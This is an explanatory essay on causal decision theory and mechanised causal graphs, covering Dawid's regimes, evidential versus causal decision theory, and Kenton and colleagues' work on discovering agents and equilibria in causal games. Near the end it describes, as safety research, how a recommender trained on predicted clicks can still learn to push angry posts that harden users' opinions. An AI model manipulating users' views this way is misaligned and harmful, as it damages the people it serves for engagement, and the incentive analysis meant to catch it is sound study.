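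However, severity is independent of F there, and recovery is independent of F given severity and treatment. Dawid calls a variable with these properties a sufficient covariate. The analyst can therefore take the recovery rate of treated patients at each severity level from the records and average these rates over the distribution of severity among all patients, which gives the correct 0.70.

Why should anyone believe such an independence? To answer this, Dawid separates the treatment a patient receives from the treatment the doctor intended. In the idle regime they coincide. Under an order to treat everyone they can differ, so we can ask how patients would fare under each treatment according to what the doctor had in mind for them. Nine in ten of the patients whom the clinic's doctors meant to treat are severe, against one in ten of the others, which gives these recovery rates:

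| What the doctor intended | If treated | If untreated |
|---|---|---|
| To treat | 54% | 35% |
| Not to treat | 86% | 75% |

Treatment helps both groups, but the records contain only the 54 and the 75 because every patient got what the doctor intended. Dawid calls the doctors' way of assigning treatment "ignorable" if knowing the doctor's intention would not help predict recovery under either treatment. The two rows would then be identical. We can't check this from the records because we would need the 35 and the 86. Dawid thinks the most convincing reason to believe it is knowing that a randomising device chose who got the treatment.

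The 54 per cent appears both in this table and in the records because of a further assumption, which Dawid calls distributional consistency. Patients whom the doctor meant to treat must fare the same whether she treats them on her own judgement or because of an order. In Richardson and Robins's version, an intervention has no effect if it sets a treatment to the value it would have taken anyway. The assumption could fail if, for instance, patients recovered faster when they believed that their doctor had picked the treatment for them.

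Dawid requires less of a diagram than Pearl does. The causal content of his diagrams lies entirely in independences like those above, so an arrow between two ordinary variables need not represent a cause. He is also stricter about what justifies that content. Adding F to a graph that fits the doctors' past behaviour is not enough to make it a guide to intervention, and each independence from F must be justified separately.

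The man with the headache belongs to the regimes F=1 and F=0. Dawid gives him no "intended treatment", based on the substantial assumption that a person who is still deciding typically does not have one.

### Is a free choice an intervention?

Pearl thinks that choosing an action is the same as intervening on it. In his book *Causality*, he distinguishes acts from actions. An act is behaviour seen from outside, with causes such as beliefs and habits, so an observer can predict it and treat it as evidence about those causes. An action is an option as seen by someone who is still comparing consequences. While she deliberates, she cannot predict her action or treat it as evidence. Pearl concludes that she should choose the action x with the highest expected utility under P(y | do(x)).

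This puts him on one side of a long argument in philosophy. In evidential decision theory, the best action is the one that would be the best news, so the theory uses P(y | x). In causal decision theory, only what the action would bring about counts. The theories differ in a case based on a hypothesis that the statistician R. A. Fisher considered in the 1950s. In this case, a gene makes people likely to smoke and likely to get lung cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. For someone who enjoys smoking, choosing to smoke would be evidence that she has the gene but would not harm her. Evidential decision theory seems to imply that she should abstain, while causal decision theory implies that she should smoke.

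Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), argued that much of this debate is misplaced. Both camps can calculate expected utility from conditional probabilities, but one conditions on smoking and the other on I, an action that brings smoking about. In the diagram, I and the gene each have an arrow into smoking and nothing else connects them, so smoking is evidence for the gene but I is not. The smoker's question is then whether her decision is an event like I, which is a factual matter. Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, defends the related thesis that we can regard probabilities after an intervention as conditional probabilities of a certain kind. Hitchcock, in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016), revisited the proposal to understand causal decision theory through interventions and extended it to stranger cases, such as agents with crystal balls.

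Choosing an action is sometimes clearly the same as intervening on it. Stern imagines Moriah, who wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, so people with yellowish skin are more often tired. But Moriah's reason for wanting yellowish skin has nothing to do with her iron levels, so putting on make-up gives her no reason to expect fatigue.

Dawid's idle regime helps to describe another difference between her option and the smoker's. The variable I has a value for not intervening, in which case the usual causes determine the action. Stern accepts that representing choice this way gives an agent an extra option, and he welcomes it. A habitual smoker on her way to a bar can decide for herself whether to smoke or leave it to habit, and she can sensibly ask how likely she is to smoke if she leaves it to habit.

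### Choices have causes too

The most serious objection to treating a choice as an intervention is that a person's choice may be as much an effect of her genes, upbringing and habits as anything else she does. Schwarz explains why this matters in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, a 2017 blog post. An intervention, in the technical sense, is a cause of the action that is independent of the causes already in the diagram. If those causes fully determine whether someone smokes, no such intervention exists. She still has a decision to make, and so does a robot, though few people think a robot has a will free of prior causes. Random electrical fluctuations in her muscles that made her reach for a cigarette would count as an intervention, because they are independent of her genes, but she would not have chosen anything.

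Stern agrees that agents sometimes cannot intervene and sometimes cannot tell whether they are doing so. He first considers a rule that mixes the two kinds of probability. If C is the agent's confidence that she is intervening, she weights each outcome y by

C × P(y | do(x)) + (1 − C) × P(y | x)

Suppose a new doctor at the clinic cannot measure severity but suspects that her hunches track it as closely as her predecessors' judgement did. If she is 50 per cent confident that her choice is an intervention, then under this rule treating scores 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.62 and not treating scores 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.65. She should therefore not treat the patient unless her confidence is above about 58 per cent. That seems hard to accept, since treatment is better for both severe and mild patients. Stern does not settle on this rule. In work he later published as *Decision and Intervention*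 (2019), he extends a different theory to agents who are unsure whether they are intervening.

A more modest reply to the objection is that the equality at the start of this section does not require an uncaused choice. Severity strongly influenced what the past doctors did, but conditioning still agreed with intervening once the modeller held severity fixed. Causes of a choice break the equality only if the agent does not observe them and they also affect the outcome other than through the choice.

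So the new doctor could take her own hunch into account. If she feels inclined to treat, she should compare 54 per cent with 35, and if she feels inclined not to, 86 with 75. Treating has the higher figure in both cases. Some philosophers defend smoking in Fisher's case in the same way, because someone who has already noticed her craving learns nothing more about her genes by giving in to it. But if a doctor always follows her hunches, the other action has zero probability given her hunch, and the probability of an outcome conditional on that action is undefined. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, adds that noticing an inclination is not enough if an earlier cause is also correlated with whether the agent acts on it, as can happen in Newcomb's problem, where someone has predicted the choice.

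### Uncertainty about the causes

A further difficulty is that an agent's choices can be evidence about outcomes they don't affect, even when those choices are interventions. Schwarz describes an agent who is certain that her choice does not affect some outcome but is unsure of the chances. Suppose she is choosing whether to smoke and the outcome is cancer. Under one hypothesis, the chance that she intervenes to smoke and the chance that she gets cancer are both 0.9; under the other, both are 0.1. She thinks the hypotheses equally likely, so her probability of cancer is 0.5. If she conditions on having intervened to smoke, the probability of the high-chance hypothesis rises to 0.9 and her probability of cancer becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Her choice to smoke is therefore evidence that she will get cancer, even though the intervention and the cancer are independent under both hypotheses.

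Stern's interventionist decision theory avoids this. The expected utility of an action a is

U(a) = Σ C(K) × V(do(A=a), K)

where each K is a causal hypothesis (a graph together with chances for its variables), C(K) is the agent's confidence in it, and V is the value of intervening to do a if K is true. Because the weights are the ones she had before choosing, her choice cannot shift them.

Schwarz replies that these weights make interventions unnecessary. If each hypothesis settles the facts beyond the agent's control, ordinary conditioning within it gives the causal answer. The hunch-following doctor can take "severe" and "mild" as her hypotheses, give each a weight of 0.5, and get 0.70 for treating and 0.55 for not treating, whatever caused her choice. This seems the better way to handle choices that have causes. But the doctor still has to know that severity belongs among her hypotheses,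 which is the same causal knowledge a modeller would need to use do(·).

Knowledge of the future creates a different problem. Stern imagines a pregnant woman who learns from an oracle that her baby will be born underweight. Underweight babies do better if their mothers smoked, because the low weight is then less likely to come from a dangerous genetic condition. Suppose, for illustration, that one baby in ten has the condition, that smoking and the condition each always cause low weight, and that nothing else does. Given the oracle's news, the baby certainly has the condition if she does not smoke, and has it with probability 0.1 if she does. These probabilities stay the same if she regards her choice as an intervention, even though smoking cannot change the baby's genes. An information arc in an acyclic diagram cannot represent what she has learned, because it concerns something downstream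 of her decision.

Stern has since tried to rescue Glymour and Meek's idea by restricting what counts as a choice. On roughly the view he explores, when someone faces a genuine choice, each option has an equal chance of being chosen immediately beforehand. In Schwarz's example, her chance of choosing to smoke would then be the same under both hypotheses, so her choice would not favour either one, and her probability of cancer would stay at 0.5. One objection is that people are rarely so free. Stern offers the interventionist's answer that the norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices, so an agent should plan for the possibility that hers is one.

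He leaves open whether to accept the view, and says that philosophers will find it too strict because people come to decisions with dispositions from their genes and upbringing. The clinic's doctors treated nine in ten severe cases, and treatment was the better option every time. If that record reflects how likely they were to treat just before deciding, then on this view they were not making genuine choices, even though they usually chose the better option.

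## What changes when the policy becomes a variable in the diagram?

A policy has its own causes. The clinic's doctors treated severe cases because of what they believed about the treatment. If the drug had stopped working and they had noticed, they would have stopped prescribing it. An ordinary influence diagram cannot represent this because it has nodes for severity, treatment and recovery, but none for the way recovery depends on treatment or for the doctors' decision rule. A mechanised graph adds these nodes, so it can include an arrow from the first to the second.

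### The mouse and the cheese

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) introduces mechanised graphs using the example of a mouse in a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse has probability p = 0.75 of ending up on the side it chose, and otherwise slips to the other side. X is its final position. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets a utility (U) of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if not.

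The ordinary diagram is D → X → U. The cheese has no node, because its location is part of how U depends on X. The chance of finding the cheese is:

Going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Going left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

To mechanise the graph, the modeller first gives every variable one extra parent, called its mechanism variable. The mechanism variable of X, written M(X), has the value p, the number that fixes how the mouse's position depends on its choice. Similarly, the value of M(U) is q. The value of M(D) is the mouse's decision rule, such as "go right".

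The modeller then draws arrows between the mechanism variables, to show which of them respond to which. For any p and q, going right beats going left by

(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

With the original numbers this is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, the gap between 0.70 and 0.30. The mouse should go right if p and q are both above one half or both below it, and left if one is above and the other below. If either is exactly one half, the direction makes no difference. The best rule depends on both p and q, so if the mouse adapts to its surroundings, the diagram has arrows from M(X) and M(U) to M(D). No arrows enter M(X) or M(U), because the ice and the cheese do not respond to the mouse.

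The arrows into M(D) are claims about this mouse, and an experimenter can test them. She varies one mechanism while holding the others fixed, and checks whether the decision rule changes. She may have to try several values, since moving q from 0.9 to 0.6 would leave the best direction the same. A clockwork mouse that always went right would also find the cheese 70 per cent of the time, but its graph would have no arrows into M(D).

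Dawid had drawn a similar graph in 2002, with an extra parent for each variable. According to Kenton and colleagues, he acknowledged that these parents might be linked but did not pursue the possibility.

### Moving the cheese

Suppose someone changes q from 0.9 to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left. A mouse that goes right then finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30, and a mouse that goes left finds it with probability 0.70. What happens to the mouse's chance of finding the cheese?

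| | Decision rule | Chance of finding the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | Go right | 0.70 |
| After the change, if the mouse can adapt | Go left | 0.70 |
| After the change, if the rule is already fixed | Go right | 0.30 |

Moving the cheese has no effect on the mouse's success if the mouse can adapt, but lowers its chance of success by 40 percentage points if it cannot. A modeller who has only D → X → U and the probabilities cannot tell which of these someone means by "the effect of moving the cheese".

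Hammond and colleagues call a change made before the agent settles its policy a pre-policy intervention, and one made afterwards a post-policy intervention. In a mechanised graph, a pre-policy intervention sets M(U), which affects M(D) through the arrow from M(U) to M(D). A post-policy intervention replaces the function for U without changing M(U), so M(D) stays the same.

This ambiguity does not affect the arrow leaving the decision. With the cheese usually on the left, P(U=1 | do(D=right)) is 0.30 whether or not the mouse knows that anyone has moved the cheese. Read causally, D → X → U still correctly describes what each action would lead to while the mechanisms stay as they are. The diagram is incomplete for questions about changing the environment, because such a change may also affect what the agent does.

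Hammond and colleagues remark that with a single agent, replacing a variable's function and intervening on its mechanism are essentially equivalent, under a condition that any agent with only one decision meets. This is true of the mouse's decision, D. Fixing the mouse's rule so that it goes left gives the same result as overriding its choice, because no other agent is adapting to the rule. But the remark cannot be true of every variable, since the two ways of changing U give 0.30 and 0.70 even though the mouse is a single agent with one decision.

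Kenton and colleagues imagine putting the mouse in the maze repeatedly, so that it can learn from earlier rounds that the cheese has moved. A change to a mechanism is then a change that applies in every round. An experimenter measures the decision rule by watching many rounds after the mouse has stopped learning. A post-policy intervention is a change in one of these later rounds, which the mouse can't learn about in time. People can adapt more quickly, because someone can tell them what has changed.

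Repetition also explains why the arrow from M(U) to M(D) seems to run backwards, from the outcome to the decision. Kenton and colleagues derive such an arrow for a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. They draw two rounds, each with its own choice, reward and mechanisms. The rule for the second round depends on the choice and reward in the first, so there is an ordinary causal path:

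reward mechanism, round 1 → reward, round 1 → decision rule, round 2

When they leave the choice and reward from round 1 out of the graph, this path becomes a direct arrow from the reward mechanism to the decision rule in round 2. They then merge each mechanism's two copies into one node. The merged graph has an arrow from the reward mechanism to the decision rule, although every step that arrow summarises runs forwards in time. Observing the merged decision rule means observing the rule in round 2, while intervening on it means setting the rule in both rounds.

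### Which mechanisms matter to a decision rule?

With three variables, it is easy to work out what the best rule depends on. For larger diagrams, there is a test that uses only the arrows. Koller and Milch (2001) developed it in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* to simplify games with several players. They called decision A strategically relevant to decision B if the person making B needs to consider the decision rule at A to choose well. Both Kenton et al. and Hammond et al. apply the same test to chance and utility variables.

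*S-reachability* tests whether the mechanism of a variable V matters to a decision D. V is s-reachable from D if, when a new parent V′ is added to V, there is an open path from V′ to any of the agent's utility nodes downstream of D, given D and everything the agent observes before choosing. A path is open if V′ could be informative along it.

A known variable in the middle of a path blocks it, unless two of the path's arrows point into that variable. When two arrows do, the path is blocked there unless the agent knows the variable or something downstream of it. For example, two independent causes of an event become informative about each other once someone learns that the event happened.

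In the mouse's diagram, a new parent of X reaches U along X′ → X → U, and a new parent of U reaches U directly. Neither path contains anything the mouse knows, so X and U are both s-reachable, which agrees with the formula.

The clinic shows how the test can rule an arrow out. Take the version in which treatment lowers utility by 0.15. Treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.20 for severe patients and by 0.10 for mild ones. If the clinic cannot tell them apart, and a share s of its patients is severe, treating everyone changes expected utility by

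0.20s + 0.10(1 − s) − 0.15 = 0.10s − 0.05

The clinic's best rule depends on how common severe illness is. It should treat everyone if more than half of its patients are severely ill and nobody if fewer than half are. The test gives the same answer, because the path S′ → S → R → U is open, which means there should be an arrow from M(S) to M(D).

If the clinic has the test for severity, its best rule is to treat only severe patients, however many of them there are. In the diagram, the test adds an information arc from S to D. Observing S blocks the path, so the mechanism arrow from M(S) to M(D) disappears.

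Koller and Milch proved that their criterion is sound and complete, which means that V's mechanism matters to the decision under some choice of probabilities and utilities if and only if V is s-reachable. The mechanism of an s-reachable V may still not matter under the actual probabilities and utilities. For example, when treatment has no cost, the clinic without a test should treat everyone whatever the share of severe cases, but the arrow from M(S) stays in the graph because the share would matter with other recovery rates.

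Kenton and colleagues prove that the arrows found by experiment match s-reachability if the agent chooses the best action in every situation it could face and always breaks ties the same way, so that it never changes its decision rule without a reason. The proof also assumes that the experimenter can set the mechanisms freely and make the agent aware of each change. The clockwork mouse does not choose the best action in every situation, so s-reachability predicts two arrows that its graph does not have.

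Weaker assumptions about the agent can produce more arrows. Hammond and colleagues let the modeller specify how agents choose their rules, and consider agents who maximise only their overall expected utility. A clinic like this gains nothing from having a good rule for situations that never arise. If the share of severe patients fell to zero, "treat severe cases" and "treat nobody" would be equally good rules. The set of best rules therefore depends on the share of severe patients even when the clinic has the test, and the arrow from M(S) to M(D) returns.

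### Mechanisms that depend on each other

Causal modellers usually assume that mechanisms are independent. Kenton and colleagues divide this assumption into two parts: changing one mechanism does not change any other, and knowing one mechanism gives no information about the others. In their example, some countries are more mountainous than others, but the physical law relating altitude to temperature is the same in all of them. Researchers can therefore learn the law in one country and use it in another.

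An adaptive mouse violates both parts of the assumption that mechanisms are independent. Changing the location of the cheese changes the mouse's decision rule, and someone who knows that p is 0.75 and sees that the mouse has settled on going right can infer that the cheese is probably on the right. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the assumption fails for an agent's decision rule and for every mechanism that is strategically relevant to it. They expect methods that rely on independent mechanisms to have trouble with sociological data and with data from programs that are still learning.

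The failure can mislead someone who combines data from several environments. Suppose a researcher collects records from many mazes. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 in four out of five mazes and with probability 0.1 in the rest, and every mouse has adapted to its own maze. The mice that go right find the cheese 70 per cent of the time, and so do the mice that go left, so direction appears to make no difference. But sending every mouse right would give a success rate of 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.62, and sending every mouse left would give 0.38.

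The cheese's mechanism is now a common cause of the choice and the outcome, as severity was in the clinic's records. The mechanisms are constant within a single maze, so conditioning on an action that the mouse sometimes takes still gives the same result as intervening on it.

The mechanisms of chance and utility variables can respond to one another too. Everitt and colleagues had proposed a safer design for the system that recommends posts: reward it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. In their diagram, the user's later opinions do not affect the utility, so they concluded that the system would have no incentive to change them. Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, point out that this depends on where the click predictions come from. If engineers fit the predictions to past data about users, a change in how posts influence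 opinions will change the predictions, and so the rule that does best:

M(later opinions) → M(utility) → M(recommendation)

The system's rule then adapts to how its posts influence people, which the design was supposed to prevent. If the predictions come from somewhere else, the first arrow may be absent and the original conclusion may stand. The ordinary diagram is the same in both cases. Kenton and colleagues say that such diagrams are a reliable guide to incentives only if no arrows enter the mechanisms of the chance and utility variables.

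### When decision rules depend on each other

An ordinary influence diagram cannot contain a cycle, but the arrows between mechanisms can form one. For example, a man hides a key in a drawer or on a shelf, forgets where he put it, and later has time to look in only one place. The best place to hide the key depends on his rule for looking, and vice versa, so each decision's mechanism has an arrow into the other's. The two solutions without randomness are to always hide and look in the drawer, or to always hide and look on the shelf.

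Cycles are common when there are several agents. Hammond and colleagues give an example in which a worker, who is hard-working or lazy with equal probability, decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system takes as input whether she went, but not whether she is hard-working. The worker gains 5 from getting a job and loses 1 from going to university if she is hard-working, or 2 if she is lazy. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one and loses 1 from rejecting a hard worker.

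The worker's best rule depends on whom the firm hires. The firm's best rule also depends on the worker's rule, because a degree is a sign of hard work only if hard workers are more likely to get one. In terms of s-reachability, the worker's rule and her temperament both have arrows into her education, and the firm observes her education, which opens the path from her rule to the firm's utility.

A pair of rules solves the cycle if each is a best response to the other, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. This game has three kinds of equilibrium:

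- Nobody goes to university, and the firm hires people without degrees. The worker's expected utility is 5.
- Half of the hard workers go and no lazy ones do. The firm hires every graduate and four-fifths of the others. Her expected utility is 4.
- Everyone goes, and the firm hires graduates but at most three-fifths of those without degrees. Her expected utility is 3.5.

A causal question can therefore have several correct answers, one for each equilibrium. The answers also depend on whether the question concerns an action or a rule, and whether it involves observing or intervening:

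| Question | The worker's expected utility |
|---|---|
| We learn that she went to university. | 3.5 or 4 |
| We learn that her rule is always to go. | 3.5 |
| Someone sends her after the firm has settled its hiring rule. | Between −1.5 and 3.5 |
| Before the firm settles its rule, it learns that a lottery will send half of all workers. | 4.25 |

The −1.5 comes from the equilibrium in which nobody goes to university. The firm never meets a graduate there, so its rule may be to reject all graduates. A worker sent to university under that rule gets no job and loses 1.5 on average. If the firm had known in advance that everyone would go, it would have hired them all, and she would have got 3.5.

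The lottery also shows how conditioning on a decision rule differs from intervening on it. No equilibrium has the worker going to university with probability one half whatever her temperament, so conditioning on that rule leaves no equilibrium and the question has no answer. If we intervene to impose the rule, the firm adapts to it. A degree no longer gives any information about temperament, the firm hires everyone, and the worker gets 5 minus an average cost of 0.75, or 4.25.

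Hammond and colleagues suggest asking whether a claim is true in every equilibrium, or reporting the highest and lowest values across equilibria. A cycle may also have no solution. Suppose Anna and Ben each put down a coin, and Anna wins if the coins match while Ben wins if they differ. If each must always play heads or always play tails, one of them will want to switch in all four combinations. If they can randomise, there is a solution, in which both play heads half the time. Kenton and colleagues avoid these problems by assuming exactly one solution exists before and after every intervention.

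### Changes that only some agents know about

With several agents, a change may be pre-policy for one and post-policy for another. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends mechanised graphs to such cases. The method works out each agent's rule in the version of the game the agent knows about, fixes that rule, and then applies the changes the agent does not see. Pre-policy and post-policy interventions are the special cases in which an agent sees all the changes or none, respectively.

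One of their examples is the prisoner's dilemma. If Alice and Bob both stay silent, each spends one year in jail. If both betray each other, each spends two. If only one betrays, the betrayer goes free and the other gets five years. The only equilibrium is for both to betray, for a total of four years. Suppose the authorities decide to release both prisoners if both stay silent, but tell only Alice. Bob still betrays her. Alice thinks mutual silence is now an equilibrium too, so she may stay silent. If she stays silent half the time, the expected total rises to 4.5 years, even though the authorities only made the penalties lighter.

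This result depends on what Alice believes about Bob. If she knew that nobody had told him, she would expect him to betray her and would do the same. The modeller may therefore need to specify what each agent thinks the others know, as well as which changes each agent knows about.

Mishra and colleagues also use mechanised graphs to represent commitment, in which one player announces a rule and is bound by it before the other chooses. In the graph, this is an intervention on the first player's decision rule. In one of their games, the first player has an action that is better for her whatever the other does, so in equilibrium she takes it and gets a payoff of 2. If she commits to her other action, the second player changes his reply and she gets 3. She gains because he responds to her rule, and if she switched actions after he had settled on his reply, she would get less than 2.

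### Settable systems

Economists had met similar problems earlier. In *Settable Systems*, White and Chalak (2009) suggest that Pearl's causal model may have had less influence in economics than elsewhere partly because it is poorly suited to optimisation, equilibrium and learning. They propose an extension to handle all three and illustrate it with examples from game theory and machine learning.

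Their main device is to give each variable two roles. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, a variable's value can be a *response*, which its equation determines, or a *setting*, which someone imposes from outside. Because variables respond to the settings of other variables, causal questions stay well defined when a cycle has several solutions or none. In the coin game, when Ben's setting is heads, Anna's response is heads, and when Anna's setting is heads, Ben's response is tails. Both statements are true even though no pair of fixed rules satisfies both players.

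According to Hammond and colleagues, settable systems differ from their own mechanised games mainly in how much the modeller has to specify. A settable system includes the procedure by which agents choose their actions and, if there are several equilibria, the procedure that selects one, so it gives a single answer. A mechanised game requires only an assumption about which decision rules count as rational, and may give a set of answers. A mechanised game therefore suits a modeller who knows what the agents want but not how they choose their actions.

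The extra detail matters for predicting how an agent behaves while it is still adapting. Suppose the mouse goes to whichever side had the cheese more often in the last ten rounds. After someone moves the cheese, the mouse will typically take five or six rounds to switch sides, succeeding about 30 per cent of the time before the switch and about 70 per cent afterwards. The mechanised graph gives the first figure as the result of a post-policy intervention and the second as the result of a pre-policy intervention, but a modeller needs the learning procedure to predict when the mouse will switch.

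## If a policy was produced by training, what does the decision node stand for?

Suppose engineers train an artificial mouse in the icy maze until it settles on going right, then switch off its learning. It now behaves like the clockwork mouse, which goes right because its maker built it that way. If someone moves the cheese, both mice will still go right. A modeller who draws the trained mouse's choice as a rectangle therefore has to say what the rectangle refers to. It can refer to the training process, which would have produced a different rule if the cheese had been on the left. The finished mouse no longer selects a rule, so an oval would describe it better.

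The arrow leaving the decision node means the same thing whether or not training produced the policy. Going right leads to the cheese with probability 0.70, whether a trained mouse, a clockwork mouse or an experimenter sets the direction.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

Kenton and colleagues use this distinction to define an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

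A definition based only on what a system actually does would have trouble separating the two. In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed calling a system an agent if an objective provides a compact description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition may count the rock as an agent. The definition also works badly for simple choices, since no objective could describe "go right" more briefly than those two words do.

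Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Most policies learned this way would change only if someone retrained them, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process is an agent and the learned policy generally is not.

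This holds even for a frozen chess program, which responds to every move its opponent makes, because its responses all follow one fixed decision rule. The definition concerns whether that rule would change if moves had different consequences. If tournament organisers announced that a player now wins by losing her queen, a human player would start giving hers away, but the program would go on protecting its queen. Kenton and colleagues accept that finding goal-directed behaviour will often require including the process that created the system. The drawback is that a decision node may refer to something that happened months before the action.

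### Finding the decisions by experiment

The definition comes with a procedure for discovering agents. An experimenter starts with a list of variables and a way to measure and set each variable and its mechanism. She varies each variable or mechanism in turn while holding everything else fixed, as in the maze, and draws an arrow from it to whatever responds. This gives her a mechanised graph with no decisions or utilities labelled yet.

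To find the labels, she looks for what Kenton and colleagues call terminal arrows. An arrow from M(W) to M(V) is terminal if it passes two tests:

- M(V) still responds to M(W) after she has stopped W from affecting any other variable. This shows that W matters for its own sake.
- M(V) no longer responds to M(W) after she has stopped V from affecting any other variable. This shows that V adapts because of its effects.

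A variable whose mechanism receives a terminal arrow is a decision, and a variable whose mechanism sends one is a utility.

In the maze, the arrow from M(U) to M(D) passes both tests. Finding the cheese affects nothing else in the graph, so the first test has nothing to cut. In the second test, the experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. The mouse then keeps the same rule when the cheese moves, because changing it would gain nothing. The arrow from M(X) to M(D) fails the first test, because the mouse has no reason to care about the ice if its position has no bearing on finding the cheese. The procedure therefore labels D a decision, U a utility and X a chance variable. A device that merely pointed at the usual location of the cheese would fail the second test, because it would still point there if its pointing had no effects.

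Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the true diagram under five assumptions. Three have come up already: agents choose the best action in every situation, they always break ties the same way, and the experimenter can set the mechanisms freely and the agents know about the changes. The other two are that only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows, and that each agent's decisions and utilities form a connected group, separate from every other agent's.

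The assumption about separate groups excludes some ordinary situations. If a person and a robot share one utility, the procedure treats them as a single agent. If someone's decision affects her own payoff only by changing another agent's decision rule, the procedure labels her decision a chance variable.

The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose a blueprint determines how a factory builds a thermometer, and the thermometer's construction determines whether its readings are correct. With all three variables in the graph, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, or the utility if she leaves out correctness instead. None of these graphs is mistaken, so one can't say whether the thermometer is a decision before choosing the variables.

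### Systems that adapt without retraining

Many current AI systems change their behaviour while their weights, the numbers that training sets, stay fixed. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) describes how experience can influence an agent built on a large language model through either its weights or its context, the input it receives. According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), developers deploy most such agents with frozen weights because updating them is costly and complex, so these agents can adapt only through their input.

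Some of this adaptation resembles training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a language model can improve its policy when its prompt contains a history of states, actions and rewards. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Agentic In-Context Learning*, construct transformers (the type of network behind most language models) that approximate reinforcement learning algorithms over a limited number of steps without changing their parameters. *Zeva* (2026) describes a robot controller with fixed parameters that uses a record of the effects of its earlier actions.

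Whether such a system counts as an agent after training ends can depend on how its rule is described. Suppose a mouse with fixed wiring occasionally tries both directions and otherwise goes whichever way has led to the cheese more often in the last fifty rounds. Its rule for choosing a direction from those fifty rounds never changes, but its rule for a single round is "go right" until someone moves the cheese and "go left" some time afterwards. Kenton and colleagues describe their own mouse by its single-round rule and leave earlier rounds out of the graph. On that description, the fixed wiring is a learning procedure and the mouse is an agent.

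Their reason for counting humans as agents supports the same conclusion. People usually adapt when told that their actions will have different consequences, and Kenton and colleagues remark that natural language makes it easy to tell them. A change announced in a language model's context is likewise a pre-policy intervention for the running system, even though it comes too late for the training process.

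But an agent that can take in new information may still fail to adapt to it. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) distinguishes acting and observing the results from using those results to improve a predictive model, and cites work in which agents discovered information but failed to act on it. A coding agent might stop using a command after seeing that it now deletes files, yet keep a habit from training that no longer serves any purpose. Such an agent adapts to the first change while running but would need retraining to adapt to the second, so a modeller needs to test each kind of change separately.

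The part that adapts may also lie outside the language model. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (2026) puts a small learning program around a frozen agent. Only the program's estimates and the interaction history change, and the combined system's behaviour changes with them. A modeller who studied only the language model would miss the adaptation to the user.

### A recommender trained on predicted clicks

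A diagram that identifies the adaptive process must also show what that process adapts to. Everitt and colleagues say that a variable X has an instrumental control incentive if, under every optimal policy, the decision's influence on X affects expected utility. They prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node.

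If clicks are the utility, the path from recommended posts through the user's later opinions to clicks meets this criterion. Their redesign rewards predicted clicks instead, which removes that path from the graph.

An invented example shows how the incentive can survive in the system. Users with mild opinions click on 30 per cent of calm posts and 20 per cent of angry ones. A long run of angry posts hardens the opinions of half of them, and those users then click on 60 per cent of angry posts. The click rate at the end of such a run is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40. A predictor fitted to records from the end of runs, with users' original opinions as input, forecasts 40 per cent for an angry run and 30 per cent for a calm one. A recommender trained on these forecasts will choose angry posts. If angry posts had no effect on opinions, the forecast for them would be 20 per cent and the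 recommender would choose calm ones.

So the training process adapts to how posts change opinions, even though the recommender's utility never includes an opinion it has changed. Everitt and colleagues anticipated this danger and warned that the predictions must concern the original user. They suggested fitting the model to the clicks each post would receive if offered on its own, which in the example would give the harmless forecast of 20 per cent.

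### An actor and its critic

Some reinforcement learning systems have two parts, an actor and a critic. In the one-step version that Kenton and colleagues analyse, the actor chooses an action A, which affects a state S and through it a reward R. The critic produces Q, a list of predicted rewards with one entry for each action. The actor's score, Y, is the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's score is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when the prediction is correct.

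If the first action brings a reward of 1 and the second brings nothing, the critic learns to predict this and the actor learns to take the first action. If someone swaps the rewards, the critic's predictions change and the actor then switches to the second action. In any ordinary sense, the whole system is trying to get the reward.

A modeller might still treat the actor as machinery that carries out the critic's advice, and draw only Q as a decision. The advice reaches the actor through training, as an arrow from M(Q) to M(A), so the ordinary graph has no arrow from Q to A. The directed path from Q to W runs through Y and bypasses the state S and the reward R, so by the criterion for instrumental control, the system has no incentive to influence either. Kenton and colleagues credit Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, with raising this problem in 2019 as a reason to doubt incentive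 analysis.

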